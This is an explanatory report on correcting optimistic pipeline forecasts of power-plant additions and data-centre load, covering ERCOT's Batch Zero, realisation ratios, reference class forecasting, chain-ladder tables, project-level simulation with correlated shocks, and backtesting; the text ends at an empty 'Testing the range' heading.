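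The rules allow ERCOT to ask for an adjustment if it has "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information," as Texas Scorecard quotes them. In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave regulators two methods. One was a discount based on how many of the computing loads due by March 1, 2026 had connected. The other was to count loads that qualified for Batch Zero, a new study that considers large loads together instead of one at a time.

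ERCOT preferred Batch Zero, and in June the state's utility commission agreed. According to ERCOT (2026), the process sorts more than 450 GW of requests into three groups. Base load is mature enough to receive all the power requested. For studied load, ERCOT works out how much the grid can serve. Excluded load waits for a later batch. ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify as base or studied load. The commission told ERCOT to build the forecast on the base load.

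Commissioners said this would ground planning in actual numbers. Batch Zero requires much better evidence than an officer's letter, but only the rejected method was backed by a record of outcomes, and nobody yet knows how much of the base load will connect on time. If ERCOT counts base load at its full requested size, it will also discard the useful 2025 finding that data centers used only half the power they had requested.

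By July, ERCOT expected demand to double by 2032, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026). Twice the 2023 demand record would be 171 GW, less than half the April forecast for 2032.

#### The audit

The adjusted forecast was due in August. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect, and ERCOT (2026) postponed the final sorting of loads. ERCOT sent utilities a provisional version on September 3, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). A load can still lose its place if it fails verification. ERCOT plans to file the results on December 10, a week before the commission meets.

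The audit shows how much the reliability of a cut-off depends on the evidence developers must provide. Developers had only needed to submit a legal declaration to show that they had met several of the requirements, such as ordering equipment or hiring a contractor. ERCOT can now ask for the purchase orders and contracts, and it plans to inspect some sites that are due to connect soon.

ERCOT also delayed projects that had passed nearly every stage. In August, 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines needed only ERCOT's approval to switch on. Their combined peak demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years. ERCOT paused those approvals until it completes the verification. Forecasters could not have predicted this delay from the projects' stage labels.

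A size limit can also leave out capacity. Batch Zero covers loads of at least 75 MW. In April, another 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 MW totaled about 8.8 GW. The pause doesn't apply to them, and a forecast based on Batch Zero will miss them unless ERCOT adds them separately.

### Questions to ask about a chart that extends past today

- **Where do the observations end?** The chart should mark that date. A point for last month may also be a projection that nobody has updated.
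- **Does the fitted line use any planned points?** If it does, ask for the growth rate without them, and for the rate if the largest planned projects open a year late.
- **Which projects did the forecaster include?** "Under construction" and "signed an agreement" are very different standards, and each needs its own record of how many projects opened and when.
- **What does the discount cover?** It may allow for cancellation, delay, smaller size or low use. Check that it doesn't count the same problem twice, and that it comes from projects like the ones on the list.
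- **How does the forecast handle projects that nobody has announced?** If it leaves them out, a decline in the later years may only mean that developers haven't made their plans yet.
- **Is the chart showing a total or a record?** One late project may hardly change a total, but it can move a record by a year.
- **What did the previous edition forecast for this year?** If the publisher has kept it, comparing it with what opened is the quickest test of the method. If the publisher has overwritten it, look for an archived copy before relying on the new one.

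## Correcting a pipeline total with past results

The simplest way to correct a planned total is to multiply it by a past realisation ratio for the same horizon. The one-year ratios for American power plants were 83% in 2017 and 84% in 2025. Applying them to the 86 GW planned for 2026 gives a forecast of 71 to 72 GW.

A range of 1 GW is far too narrow because it comes from two years that happened to be similar. Adding 2024 widens it. Developers planned 62.8 GW for that year (EIA, *Solar and battery storage to make up 81%*, 2024) and built 48.6 GW (Utility Dive, *Solar and battery storage will lead new generation in 2025*, 2025). The last column below applies each year's ratio of built to planned capacity to the 2026 plan.

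| Year | Planned at the start (GW) | Built (GW) | Realisation ratio | Forecast for 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 20 | about 20 | about 100% | 86 |
| 2017 | 25.1 | 20.9 | 83% | 72 |
| 2024 | 62.8 | 48.6 | 77% | 67 |
| 2025 | 63 | 53 | 84% | 72 |

### How wide the range should be

Even the range from 67 to 86 GW has only a 60% chance of containing the 2026 result if the ratio varies at random from year to year, with no trend. The 2026 ratio would be equally likely to hold any rank among the five years, so it would have a one-in-five chance of falling below all four earlier ratios and the same chance of exceeding them all. A range drawn from two past years would contain the result a third of the time.

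The plans for 2014 and 2017 were also less than a third the size of the 2026 plan. Combined-cycle gas made up 40% of the 2017 plan, whereas solar and batteries make up 78% of the 2026 plan, and solar has had at least one much worse year. Developers planned 29.1 GW of solar for 2023 and built 18.4 GW, according to EcoWatch's *Solar Energy and Battery Storage to Comprise 81% of New Electricity Generation* (2024). That ratio, 63%, would reduce 86 GW to 54 GW.

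A fair forecast in January 2026 would therefore have been about 71 GW, with a range of 55 to 86 GW. The low end allows for a year as bad as 2023 was for solar, and the high end for a repeat of 2014.

### What the 2026 figures add

Eleven months later, a forecaster can narrow that range. Over the 12 months to the end of September 2026, Voltgrid News reports increases of 27.6 GW for solar, 18.2 GW for batteries, 10.0 GW for wind and 5.8 GW for gas, or 61.6 GW in all. These 12 months share nine with calendar 2026, which gives a simple check:

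Additions in 2026 = 61.6 GW − additions in the last quarter of 2025 + additions in the last quarter of 2026.

Developers would have to add about 10 GW more in the last quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025 to reach 71 or 72 GW, and 24 GW more to finish the whole plan. The check is slightly rough because the 12-month figures are net of retirements.

In its November outlook, EIA expected solar capacity to grow by 31 GW and wind capacity by 10 GW in 2026. If battery and gas additions match their latest 12-month totals, the year's additions would be about 65 GW, or 76% of the planned amount.

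Scaling up the first half of the year gives a similar answer if two large projects are counted separately. In 2025, developers built 42% of the year's total by the end of June. They built about 28.6 GW in the first half of 2026, which would mean 68 GW for the year if the share were the same. But 4.45 GW of that came from SunZia and Vineyard Wind 1, and the second half is unlikely to include anything similar. Scaling up only the rest and then adding those two projects gives 62 GW.

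Another approach is to discount the planned increase over the previous year instead of the whole plan. Developers had built 40.4 GW in 2023, so the 2024 plan called for 22.4 GW more. They built 8.2 GW more, or 37% of the planned increase. In 2025 they built 31% of it. The 2026 plan calls for 33 GW more than they built in 2025, and 31% to 37% of that would bring the total to between 63 and 65 GW. This is close to the other estimates, but it uses only two years of data. The method also fails when applied to solar alone, because solar developers planned a small increase for 2025 and built less than in 2024.

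The best estimate in early December is therefore about 65 GW, and a range of 60 to 72 GW seems reasonable. The simple ratio correction now looks too high, though it was much closer to this estimate than the plan was. EIA's October figures are due on December 23.

Most of the missing capacity is delayed, not cancelled. SynMax's *860M July Update Review* (2026) counts 289 delays totaling 32.1 GW in one monthly update of the EIA list, while seven projects totaling 1.0 GW moved to earlier dates. Developers cancelled only about 0.4 GW. Not all the delayed projects were due in 2026, but those that were will make the 2027 plan look larger.

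A completion ratio has to cover the same part of the year as the list of projects it corrects. In January 2026, developers planned to build about 79 GW of solar, batteries and wind that year. By the end of March, they had built 8 GW of clean power and still had 79.7 GW due that year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2026). The remaining plan was about as large as the original, with three fewer months to build it, although the two counts may measure capacity differently. Applying January's 84% ratio to the remaining capacity would have raised the forecast when it should have fallen. In 2025, developers built 74% of the capacity still planned at midyear.

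### Reference class forecasting

A single ratio gives a forecast for the total. The owner of one plant can't use it to work out how much delay to allow for, or how likely that allowance is to be enough. Reference class forecasting estimates both from the whole spread of past results.

Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from how similar cases turned out, which people now call the outside view, instead of from the details of the project itself (the inside view). Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, presented the idea as a practical method for estimating large projects. It has four steps:

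1. **Choose comparable past projects.** They should have been at the same stage when their developers made the estimate, and the choice should include the ones that went badly.
2. **List how each one turned out against its estimate.** Suppose ten battery plants opened 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 months late. (These figures are invented.) The average delay is 5.6 months, and the median is 3.5.
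3. **Place the new project among them.** With no good evidence that it differs from the others, assume it is typical. With some evidence, move it part of the way.
4. **Choose an acceptable risk and read off the allowance.** Eight of the ten plants opened within eight months of their dates, so an owner who will accept a 20% risk of being late should add eight months. One who will accept a 50% risk can add three or four.

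The third step is where optimism can return, because almost every developer can think of reasons why its project is better than average. Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for limiting this:

Corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (own estimate − class average).

Predictability is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and what happened, from 0 for worthless estimates to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose an analyst who has visited the site expects the new battery plant to be one month late, and the correlation for such judgments is 0.4. The corrected estimate starts at the baseline of 5.6 months and moves 40% of the way toward the analyst's estimate, which gives 5.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 5.6), or about 3.8 months. If the analyst has no record to calculate the correlation from, a low value is safer.

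The allowance in the fourth step depends on how much risk the user can accept. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, a study of an Australian state road authority, describes the same choice for costs. Estimators take the distribution of past overruns, decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept, and add the corresponding percentage to the base estimate.

Giving every project the eight-month allowance would make the pipeline total too low, because the allowance is deliberately too long for most projects. The forecaster needs the whole distribution of delays to estimate a total. In the invented example, 20% of the capacity would open on time, 70% would open within six months and 10% would be more than a year late.

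### Official allowances in Britain

The British government has used this approach for more than 20 years. It made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The American Planning Association recommended the method in 2005, but it did not catch on in the United States.

The rules are part of a wider appraisal system, in which officials compare the costs, benefits and risks of different options before the government commits money. *The Green Book* (2026) is the main guide. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias tells officials to explicitly adjust a project's cost, benefits and duration using data from past or similar projects, and then to allow for whatever is unusual about the new one. For officials without good data of their own, the guidance supplies standard percentages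 for broad types of project, with separate figures for cost and time.

The standard percentages are meant as a stopgap. The full text, *Optimism bias* (hosted by NHS Wales), encourages departments to collect data for future estimates and to use the best available figures in the meantime. Ten years of old EIA lists are better evidence about power plants than any general table for buildings or civil engineering.

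Even a rough allowance of this kind improves on the usual practice of adding a round number. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* criticizes the fixed contingency in traditional estimates, often 10% of the cost, as arbitrary. Dams in the schedule studies were 44% late on average, so a 10% allowance for time would have covered less than a quarter of that delay.

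### Whether the method made estimates better

The most encouraging test, *Curbing cost overruns*, covered 107 major projects and found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% before Britain introduced the method to 5% afterwards.

Builders may not have become any more efficient. Suppose a road that planners expect to cost £100 million ends up costing £138 million. If officials had raised the estimate to £131 million, the final cost would have been only 5% over. An average allowance of 31% could therefore explain the whole improvement. More accurate estimates would still be a success for forecasters, but less of one for taxpayers, who also want roads to be cheap.

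Comparing two periods also gives weak evidence about cause, because other rules, the mix of projects and construction prices may have changed at the same time. The result concerns cost, too. A good average can hide large errors in both directions, as it did in the experiments with Canadian students.

Other researchers are less convinced. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* argues that reference class forecasting was inaccurate on a large public project. One bad estimate can't refute a method meant to be right only on average, but it is a reason for caution when someone wants a precise figure for a single unusual project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review the wider literature in *Reference class forecasting* and conclude that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies.

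### Does the choice of class decide the answer?

Critics object that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing which past projects to compare with. For a Western reactor with a six-year construction schedule, the forecast construction time would be 8.7 years using the typical overrun in China (45%), 9.8 years using the worldwide average (64%), and more than 12 years using an overrun like Vogtle's.

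The objection is right that the choice of class affects the size of the correction. But all of those classes put the plant years late, so the choice matters much less when deciding whether to believe the six-year schedule. A developer who takes the inside view and ignores past projects has also, in effect, chosen a class in which every project goes to plan.

A narrow class of past projects, such as reactors of the same design by the same builder, may hold only two or three cases, while a broad class has plenty, many of them irrelevant. It is usually sensible to calculate a correction from each and give the narrow class more weight as it grows. If the two corrections differ widely, the forecast should show both results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

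The worst abuse is choosing the reference class after seeing the forecast it produces. A solar forecaster who leaves out 2023 gets a ratio of about 84% and a 2026 forecast of 36 or 37 GW, while using only 2023 gives 27 GW. There may be good reasons to treat 2023 as unusual, but the forecaster should write them down before calculating the forecast and apply the same standard to unusually good years.

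### The chain-ladder method

Reference class forecasting works best with finished projects, which are often old. The most recent plans better reflect current conditions, but many of their projects are still unbuilt. Insurers have the same difficulty. They know how much they have paid so far for last year's accidents, but they have to set money aside now for claims that will arrive or grow for years afterwards.

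Insurers usually solve this problem with the chain-ladder method, which OpenActTexts' *Chapter 14 Loss Reserving* explains for students. An insurer makes a table with a row for each accident year and a column for each year of age. Only the older rows are complete, so the known figures form a triangle. The insurer then uses the growth of the older rows to estimate the missing figures in the newer ones.

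For a pipeline, each row can hold the capacity first due in a given year. A late project stays in its original row. The invented figures below show how many GW of each year's plan developers had completed by the end of 2025. Figures in italics are estimates.

| Year due | Planned | Built by end of that year | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
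| 2023 | 28 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 24.6 | *24.9* |
| 2024 | 36 | 25.0 | 30.0 | *31.5* | *31.8* |
| 2025 | 44 | 30.0 | *36.0* | *37.8* | *38.2* |

The first step is to find how much a row usually grows in the year after its due date. The three rows with data for that year grew from a combined 60 GW (15 + 20 + 25) to 72 GW (18.5 + 23.5 + 30), a factor of 1.20. Two rows have data for the second year, when they grew from 42 GW to 44.1 GW, a factor of 1.05. Only the 2022 row has data for the third year, when it grew from 19.5 GW to 19.7 GW, a factor of 1.01.

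Multiplying along each row gives the missing values. The 2025 row goes from 30 GW to 36.0 (30 × 1.20), then 37.8 (36 × 1.05), then 38.2. Its estimated completion share is 87% (38.2 of 44 GW), although developers had built only 68% by the end of the year.

The table also shows how much carry-over developers should finish in 2026: 6.0 GW from the 2025 row, 1.5 GW from the 2024 row and about 0.3 GW from the 2023 row, or 7.8 GW in all. Suppose another 50 GW is due in 2026 for the first time. Developers built 69% of the plan on time across the four rows (90 GW out of 130), so they would finish about 35 GW of the new projects on time. Adding the carry-over gives a forecast of about 42 GW, before counting early and unlisted projects.

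Keeping late projects in their own rows also helps when plans grow quickly. In this example, developers built 36.3 GW in 2025, including late projects, or 82.5% of the 44 GW planned for that year. If the 2026 plan doubled to 88 GW, the simple ratio would give 73 GW. The chain-ladder forecast would be 69 GW, because the late projects finished in 2026 come from older, smaller plans and don't double with the new one.

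#### What the method assumes

Mack (1993), in *Distribution-free calculation of the standard error*, stated the basic assumption precisely. If C(i, k) is the running total for row i at age k, the expected total at the next age is C(i, k) × f(k), where the factor f(k) is the same for every row. Mack also showed how to calculate a standard error for the estimates without assuming a particular probability distribution.

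A short delay can break this assumption. Suppose 5 GW of the projects due in 2025 opened in January 2026 instead of December 2025. The 2025 row would start at 25 GW instead of 30, and the method would forecast a final total of 31.8 GW instead of 38.2. A delay of a few weeks would have removed 6.4 GW from the forecast, even though developers had abandoned none of the projects. A forecaster should check how many of the missing plants are nearly finished before trusting a low figure for the newest row.

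Mack's *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) points out that the method needs more assumptions than it appears to. It includes a test for calendar-year effects, which are events that change every row at once. An example for insurers might be a court ruling that raises payments, and one for power plants might be a transformer shortage, which would delay projects from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rows in the same months. The effect appears along a diagonal of the table, and the factors will carry it into later years unless the forecaster removes it.

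The table also stops after three years, so it counts plants finished after that as never built. This error is small for solar farms but makes the table useless for reactors. EIA's monthly lists go back to July 2015, which is enough for ten yearly rows of solar, wind and gas plants due from 2016 to 2025, but not for a useful table of American reactors.

### When past ratios stop working

All of these corrections assume that the new plan resembles the old ones. Rapid growth, for example, can make that assumption false, because it lowers the ratio even if developers are no slower than before.

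A subsidy deadline changes developers' behavior more directly. Under the 2025 American tax law, wind and solar developers had to start construction by July 2026 or have the plant operating by the end of 2027 to receive federal tax credits, according to Taylor and Reolfi. A solar farm that missed the first date would lose the credit if its completion slipped from December 2027 to January 2028. Developers did not have such a strong reason to finish by December in any earlier year in the record.

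The deadline could also make the list less accurate. A developer that has fallen behind has a reason to keep announcing a 2027 date, since lenders would infer from a later one that the credit is gone. EIA expects solar additions to rise from 31 GW in 2026 to 40 GW in 2027, but past ratios can't show how many delayed projects will meet the deadline. A better approach is to separate the plants that depend on the deadline and calculate the total twice, for instance with 60% and with 95% of them on time. Forecasts for 2028 need a separate discount, because some plants that would normally open that year will have opened early and others will have lost their subsidy.

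A reform that clears weak proposals from a list raises the share that gets built, while a boom in weak proposals lowers it. Suppose developers will build 13 GW of the 100 GW in a grid queue. New deposit requirements then drive out 60 GW that nobody was going to build. Developers still build 13 GW, but that is about 33% of the remaining 40 GW. Applying the old 13% to the shorter queue would give a forecast of about 5 GW. If the records are good enough, the forecaster can apply the new entry rules to an old vintage, remove the projects that would have failed them, and calculate the share of the rest that was built.

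Changes in coverage are easier to miss. EIA added Puerto Rico to its monthly inventory with the data for March 2018, so a comparison across that date should leave the island out. That change has little effect on a national total, but switching from one publisher's list to another's can cause a large error. S&P Global listed 122 GW of American solar, wind and battery projects scheduled for 2025, of which about 36 GW was under construction or in advanced development. Developers built roughly 48 GW of those technologies that year, which was about 40% of the full S&P list and more than 130% of its advanced projects. For EIA's list, which covered all types, the ratio of built to planned capacity was 84%. Applying that ratio to S&P's 122 GW would have given a forecast of 102 GW, more than twice what developers built.

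## Simulating projects one by one and testing the result

A past ratio gives the same forecast for any two lists of equal size, even if one has twice as much capacity under construction. A forecaster with project-level records can avoid this by simulating each project with its own chance of success.

### The procedure

1. Give each project a chance that its developer ever completes it, based on its stage, technology and developer.
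2. Give it a distribution of slippage, such as a 60% chance of opening on time, 30% of opening a year late and 10% of opening two years late.
3. Draw a random result for every project and add up the capacity that opens in the forecast year.
4. Add carry-over and unlisted additions, based on their size in past years.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The average is the central forecast, and the middle 90% of the runs give a range.

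Suppose developers have announced 100 GW for next year. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Listed (GW) | Chance of completion | On time, if completed | Opens next year (GW) | Ever built (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 10 | 95% | 60% | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Permitted | 20 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Announced | 70 | 15% | 3% | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Total | 100 | | | 8.5 | 30.0 |

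About 8.5 GW of the planned 100 GW opens on time, although developers eventually build 30 GW. If late projects from earlier years add 6 GW and projects that were never on the list add 2 GW, next year's additions are 16.5 GW, about a sixth of the planned total. This assumes that the list keeps late projects under their original year, so the 100 GW doesn't already include the 6 GW.

Which inputs matter most depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If developers complete only 5% of the announced projects instead of 15%, they eventually build 7 GW less, but next year's total falls by only 0.2 GW. If only 50% of the projects under construction that are eventually completed open on time, instead of 60%, next year's total falls by almost 1 GW. Someone forecasting one year ahead should therefore spend most of their time on the 10 GW under construction.

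Simple multiplication gives the averages, so the forecaster needs the simulation mainly for the range. Adding up the most likely outcome for each project does not give a reliable total, as Wheeler, Chevalier and Pandey (2026) show in *Congestion Price Uncertainty From Interconnection Queue by Monte Carlo Sampling*. If every project in a queue has a 40% chance of completion, the single most likely combination is that developers complete none of them, but the total will almost always be close to 40%.

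A simulation doesn't need many random draws. Wheeler and colleagues simulated 195 projects in the Texas queue and found that 160 draws gave a good picture of the possible electricity prices. They also found that four times as many draws halve the random error. More draws can't correct a bad estimate of the chances, though.

### Choosing the inputs

Stage labels can be misleading. In PJM's *Commercial Probability* (2018), "under construction" means a project has signed an agreement to connect, whether or not work on the site has started. The 95% chance from the example would be much too high for such a project, because developers withdraw so many projects after signing.

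Projects also need a lot of work after the agreement is signed. Most developers surveyed for *Outlook for Pending Generation in the PJM Interconnection Queue* (Silverman, Wendling and Rizal, 2024) said their projects would need at least 24 months after signing. Only 10% expected any of their projects to open within 12 months. A project that signs in December should therefore have almost no chance of opening the following year.

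The 3% for announced projects is generous compared with the zero that Odenweller and Ueckerdt found for unfinanced hydrogen projects.

A simulation needs to draw delays from a lopsided distribution, because with a bell curve centered on the average delay, far too many projects would open early. In *Promise changes, month by month*, Poleg compares successive monthly lists of American power plants, generator by generator, and finds that developers typically move ten to thirty times as much capacity to later dates as to earlier ones.

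Few developers have a long enough record to support an estimate on its own. One solution is to blend the developer's record with the average for similar projects, giving the average the weight of, say, ten projects. If a developer has opened three plants out of three on time and the average is 60%, the blended estimate is (3 + 6) ÷ 13, or 69%. If the developer had opened 30 out of 30 on time, the estimate would be 90%.

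### Learning from unfinished projects

Hazard rates let a forecaster use an old list of projects before every one has opened or failed. The hazard of opening in a given year is the share of projects still waiting at the start of that year that open during it. A project that has waited two years without opening counts among the waiting projects in both years. The forecaster leaves it out of the calculation for later years, which haven't happened yet.

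The data should have one row for each project in each period. *The Expediting Effect of Monitoring on Infrastructural Works* (2021) uses this layout for public works, repeating each project for as many periods as it took to finish. The forecaster can then fit an ordinary logistic regression, with the project's age, stage and technology as predictors.

Cancellation needs its own hazard, because a cancelled project will almost certainly never open. Statisticians call opening and cancellation competing risks, because one prevents the other. Treating a cancelled project as missing data from the day it was cancelled, in the same way as one that is still waiting, assumes that it could still have opened at the same rate as the others.

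*Sequential Investment Under Uncertainty* (Fleten and Ullrich, 2025) shows how large the error can be. The study followed 411 groups of identical planned generators in the PJM region from 2008 to 2023, yielding 870 yearly records. In an average year, developers started building 27.4% of the groups still in planning, postponed indefinitely or cancelled 12.5%, and left 60.1% in planning.

If those rates stayed constant, after five years developers would have started building 63% of the groups, dropped 29%, and still be planning 8%. Treating the dropped groups as missing data would raise the share started to 80% (1 − 0.726⁵). The error grows over longer periods because the correct share levels off at 69% (27.4 ÷ 39.9), while the incorrect one approaches 100%.

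The forecaster can use the hazards directly in the simulation. In each simulated year, a project in planning moves to construction, drops out or stays in planning. A project under construction has its own chances of opening, staying under construction or failing. The simulation gives both the completion share and the slippage for any horizon. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) is a starting point for more elaborate methods.

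#### Samples that leave out the failures

Samples of finished projects can also give misleading development times. *Texas Wind and Solar Renewable Energy Development Timelines* (Holmes, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) found that large projects took a median of about 3.5 years from the first public record to operation. Nine of them took less than two years and 21 took more than four. Holmes and colleagues warn that their results probably understate the difficulty of development, because they chose their 76 projects from a list of plants that had opened.

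Clapin and Longden (2022), in *Waiting to generate*, studied 146 completed Australian projects and found that the time from choosing a site to completing a wind farm fell from 54–128 months before 2005 to 30–72 months after 2011. They seem to have grouped projects by the year when the developer committed to the site. If so, these figures overstate the improvement, because the sample leaves out slower projects that were still unfinished. A wind farm that began in 2016 could appear in data ending in 2022 only if it took six years or less.

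PJM's own model has a related weakness. It uses only resolved requests, meaning those where the plant has opened or the developer has withdrawn. Suppose 100 developers apply. Three years later, 5 have opened their plants, 50 have withdrawn and 45 are still waiting, of whom 20 will eventually succeed. The true completion share is 25%, but the share among resolved requests is 9% (5 out of 55). The bias shrinks as the requests get older.

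#### Finding the data

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Interconnection Queue Data Through 2024* (2025) is a free file of individual requests, with a guide to each field. Its 4,432 operating projects and 20,921 withdrawn ones are enough for this kind of model, but many dates are missing. Rand and colleagues report that the date of the signed agreement is available for 93% of the relevant projects in Texas but only 15% in PJM. Heidari (2026), in *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*, found withdrawal dates for 98% of withdrawn projects in PJM but 49% in Texas.

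MISO, in the Midwest, has 81% of agreement dates and 94% of withdrawal dates, the best combination of any region. Elsewhere, the forecaster shouldn't delete withdrawn projects that have no date, since that would make completion look more likely than it is. Comparing yearly editions of the file will at least show the year each one withdrew.

### What published models have found

A project's age is one of the most useful predictors. Fleten and Ullrich's slides on the same research, *Sequential Investment in PJM*, report that each extra year in planning roughly halves the odds that a developer starts building rather than continuing to plan, and multiplies the odds of cancellation by about 1.6. Suppose a new plan has a 40% chance of moving to construction within a year and a 5% chance of cancellation. If it is still in planning three years later, those chances would be about 7% and 26%.

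Age may not be the cause, because the best projects leave the planning stage quickly and the older group therefore contains more weak ones. This doesn't affect a forecast, but it would matter to a government that hoped to save old projects by speeding them up.

Fleten and Ullrich also found that developers were less likely to start building larger plants and more likely to start when the regional market paid more for having capacity available. They left out plants owned by regulated utilities because those companies almost never cancel. A forecast for a region with many regulated utilities would need a separate, higher chance that those utilities' projects get built.

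The cost of connecting to the grid is another strong predictor. *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses data on 4,174 requests made in PJM from 2008 through 2020, including the engineering studies for each. After the second study, about a third of projects had an estimated connection cost above $100,000 per MW. Their developers were 33% more likely than the others to withdraw before the third study. Similar projects often received very different estimates, so a model that uses only a project's size and technology will miss these differences.

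The usefulness of stage seems to vary by region. PJM's 2018 model uses stage, fuel, state, size and whether the project is a new plant or an expansion, and PJM describes projects with signed agreements as much more likely to open. But a newer model by Enverus, an energy data company, gave a different result, according to the trade publication Power Magazine. In PJM, New York, New England and the central states, Enverus found that a project's chances of opening barely improve until construction begins, because developers suspend so many projects after signing. The findings may differ because they cover different years or define construction differently. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't apply the value of a signed agreement in one region to another.

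There is much less evidence on accuracy. In its document, PJM doesn't say how well its model predicted later openings. The two academic studies were designed to explain developers' decisions, not to forecast capacity, so a forecaster who uses their results still has to test them.

### Why independent draws make the range too narrow

If every project in the example is 200 MW, the list has 500 of them. If the simulation draws each result independently, the capacity opening on time has a standard deviation of about 1 GW. Adding 8 GW for carry-over and unlisted projects gives a 90% range of 14.9 to 18.2 GW. The range is narrow because delays to some projects are usually offset by others opening on time.

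The simulation can include a shared shock, such as a transformer shortage, by first drawing the kind of year and then drawing each project's outcome. Suppose easy, ordinary and hard years are equally likely. In an easy year, the on-time chances and the carry-over are 40% higher than in the table, and in a hard year they are 40% lower.

| Kind of year | On time (GW) | Carry-over (GW) | Unlisted (GW) | Total (GW) |
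|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| Hard | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 10.7 |

The average is still 16.5 GW, but the 90% range is now about 10 to 23 GW, four times as wide. If years do vary this much, the original 90% range would contain the result only about 30% of the time.

Even weak links between projects have a large effect. For n projects of equal size, each with a chance p of opening on time and a correlation ρ between any two of them:

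Standard deviation of the share on time = √(p(1 − p) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)).

With 500 projects, each with a 50% chance, independent draws give a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 between projects raises it to 11.4 points. Adding more projects hardly reduces that figure, because the variation they share doesn't average out.

#### Evidence that projects fail together

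Heidari tested whether developers in seven American grid regions withdrew independently of one another. If they had, the variance of the monthly number of withdrawals would have been about equal to its mean. The variance was between 5 and 102 times the mean. Without each region's three largest months, it was still 3.8 to 29.7 times the mean, so the standard deviation was roughly two to five times what independence would produce.

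Many withdrawals cluster around deadlines. In California, 420 requests are recorded as withdrawn on the same date in December 2024, when a group of projects had to decide whether to continue. About 169 GW left the queue that month, which accounts for most of the decline that S&P Global reports, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026. A forecaster could have known about the deadline in advance, but not how many developers would withdraw.

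Heidari suggests that withdrawals may also spread from one project to the next, because the remaining projects pay a larger share of the cost of grid upgrades. Johnston and colleagues found little sign of this in PJM, where developers share costs in small groups and a withdrawal didn't systematically raise the others' costs. But they did find that a 10% increase in the number of projects ahead in the queue reduced a project's chance of receiving its final study in a given quarter by 12.7%. PJM's schedule allowed six months for that study, but the median wait was 15 months.

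Clustered withdrawals are only indirect evidence about capacity, since many of the projects would never have opened. The realisation ratios for American power plants are more direct evidence, and their standard deviation over the four years with data for all types is about 10 points. For a plan of 100 equal and independent projects, each with an 80% chance of opening, it would be 4 points. Four years is a small sample, and the ratios also include unlisted plants, but shared shocks would produce a difference in this direction.

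More reassuringly, Wheeler and colleagues found that adding several patterns of correlation to their Texas simulation usually made little difference to the distribution of prices. However, they invented the correlations, and the price on one power line depends on a handful of nearby plants. Correlation matters more for a national total, which adds up hundreds of projects, because independent errors largely cancel and shared ones dominate.

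Some links between projects narrow the range of results. When a developer has filed duplicate requests for one intended plant, the simulation should pick only one of them to be built. Developers surveyed by Silverman and colleagues reported very few duplicate requests, although they had an obvious reason to understate the number.

#### How large to make the shock

A rough estimate of the variation shared across projects can come from past project lists. The shared variance is the year-to-year variance in the on-time share minus the variance that independent draws would produce. If the on-time share had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and independent draws would give 5, the shared part has a standard deviation of √(12² − 5²), or about 11 points.

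Fleten and Ullrich measure something similar. They average the delay in planned opening dates for each year, separately for fossil and renewable plants, and call the result "headwinds". For years with few projects, they pull the average toward the long-run level for that technology. A forecaster could draw next year's shock from such a series, but should allow for a year worse than any on record, since a short record probably doesn't contain the worst case.

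### Testing the forecast on past lists

A simulation has many inputs, and a forecaster can adjust them until the results match the past almost perfectly. A backtest guards against this by repeating the forecast as of past dates, using only information available at the time.

For a forecast dated January 2020, the forecaster takes that month's vintage of the project data and estimates every probability from outcomes known by then. A plant that was due in 2018 and opened in 2021 has to count as unbuilt. The size of the shared shock must also be estimated from the years before 2020, or the forecast range will already reflect the pandemic. The forecaster then saves the result, moves forward a year and repeats the process.

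The simulation should be compared with simpler methods on the same dates. The table shows how this works for American power plants, using the totals from earlier sections. The ratio method multiplies the plan by the average of all earlier realisation ratios. The trend method repeats the previous year's growth in additions. The result for 2026 is the current estimate of 65 GW.

| Method | Forecast for 2025 (GW) | Forecast for 2026 (GW) | Average error (GW) |
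|---|---|---|---|
| Raw plan | 63 | 86 | 15.5 |
| Ratio | 55 | 74 | 5.4 |
| Growth trend | 58 | 58 | 6.3 |
| Average of ratio and trend | 57 | 66 | 2.3 |
| Result | 53 | about 65 | |

The raw plan clearly has the largest error, nearly three times that of the ratio. With only two years tested, the other differences are too small to mean much. The average of the two methods did best mainly because, in 2026, the ratio was too high and the trend too low. Someone who tried 20 combinations would probably find one that fit even better by chance.

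A simulation needs to beat the 5.4 GW to justify the extra work of using it to forecast the total. If it can't, it may still be worth keeping for forecasting the fuel mix, or for a year when the share of projects under construction has changed a lot.

#### Testing the range

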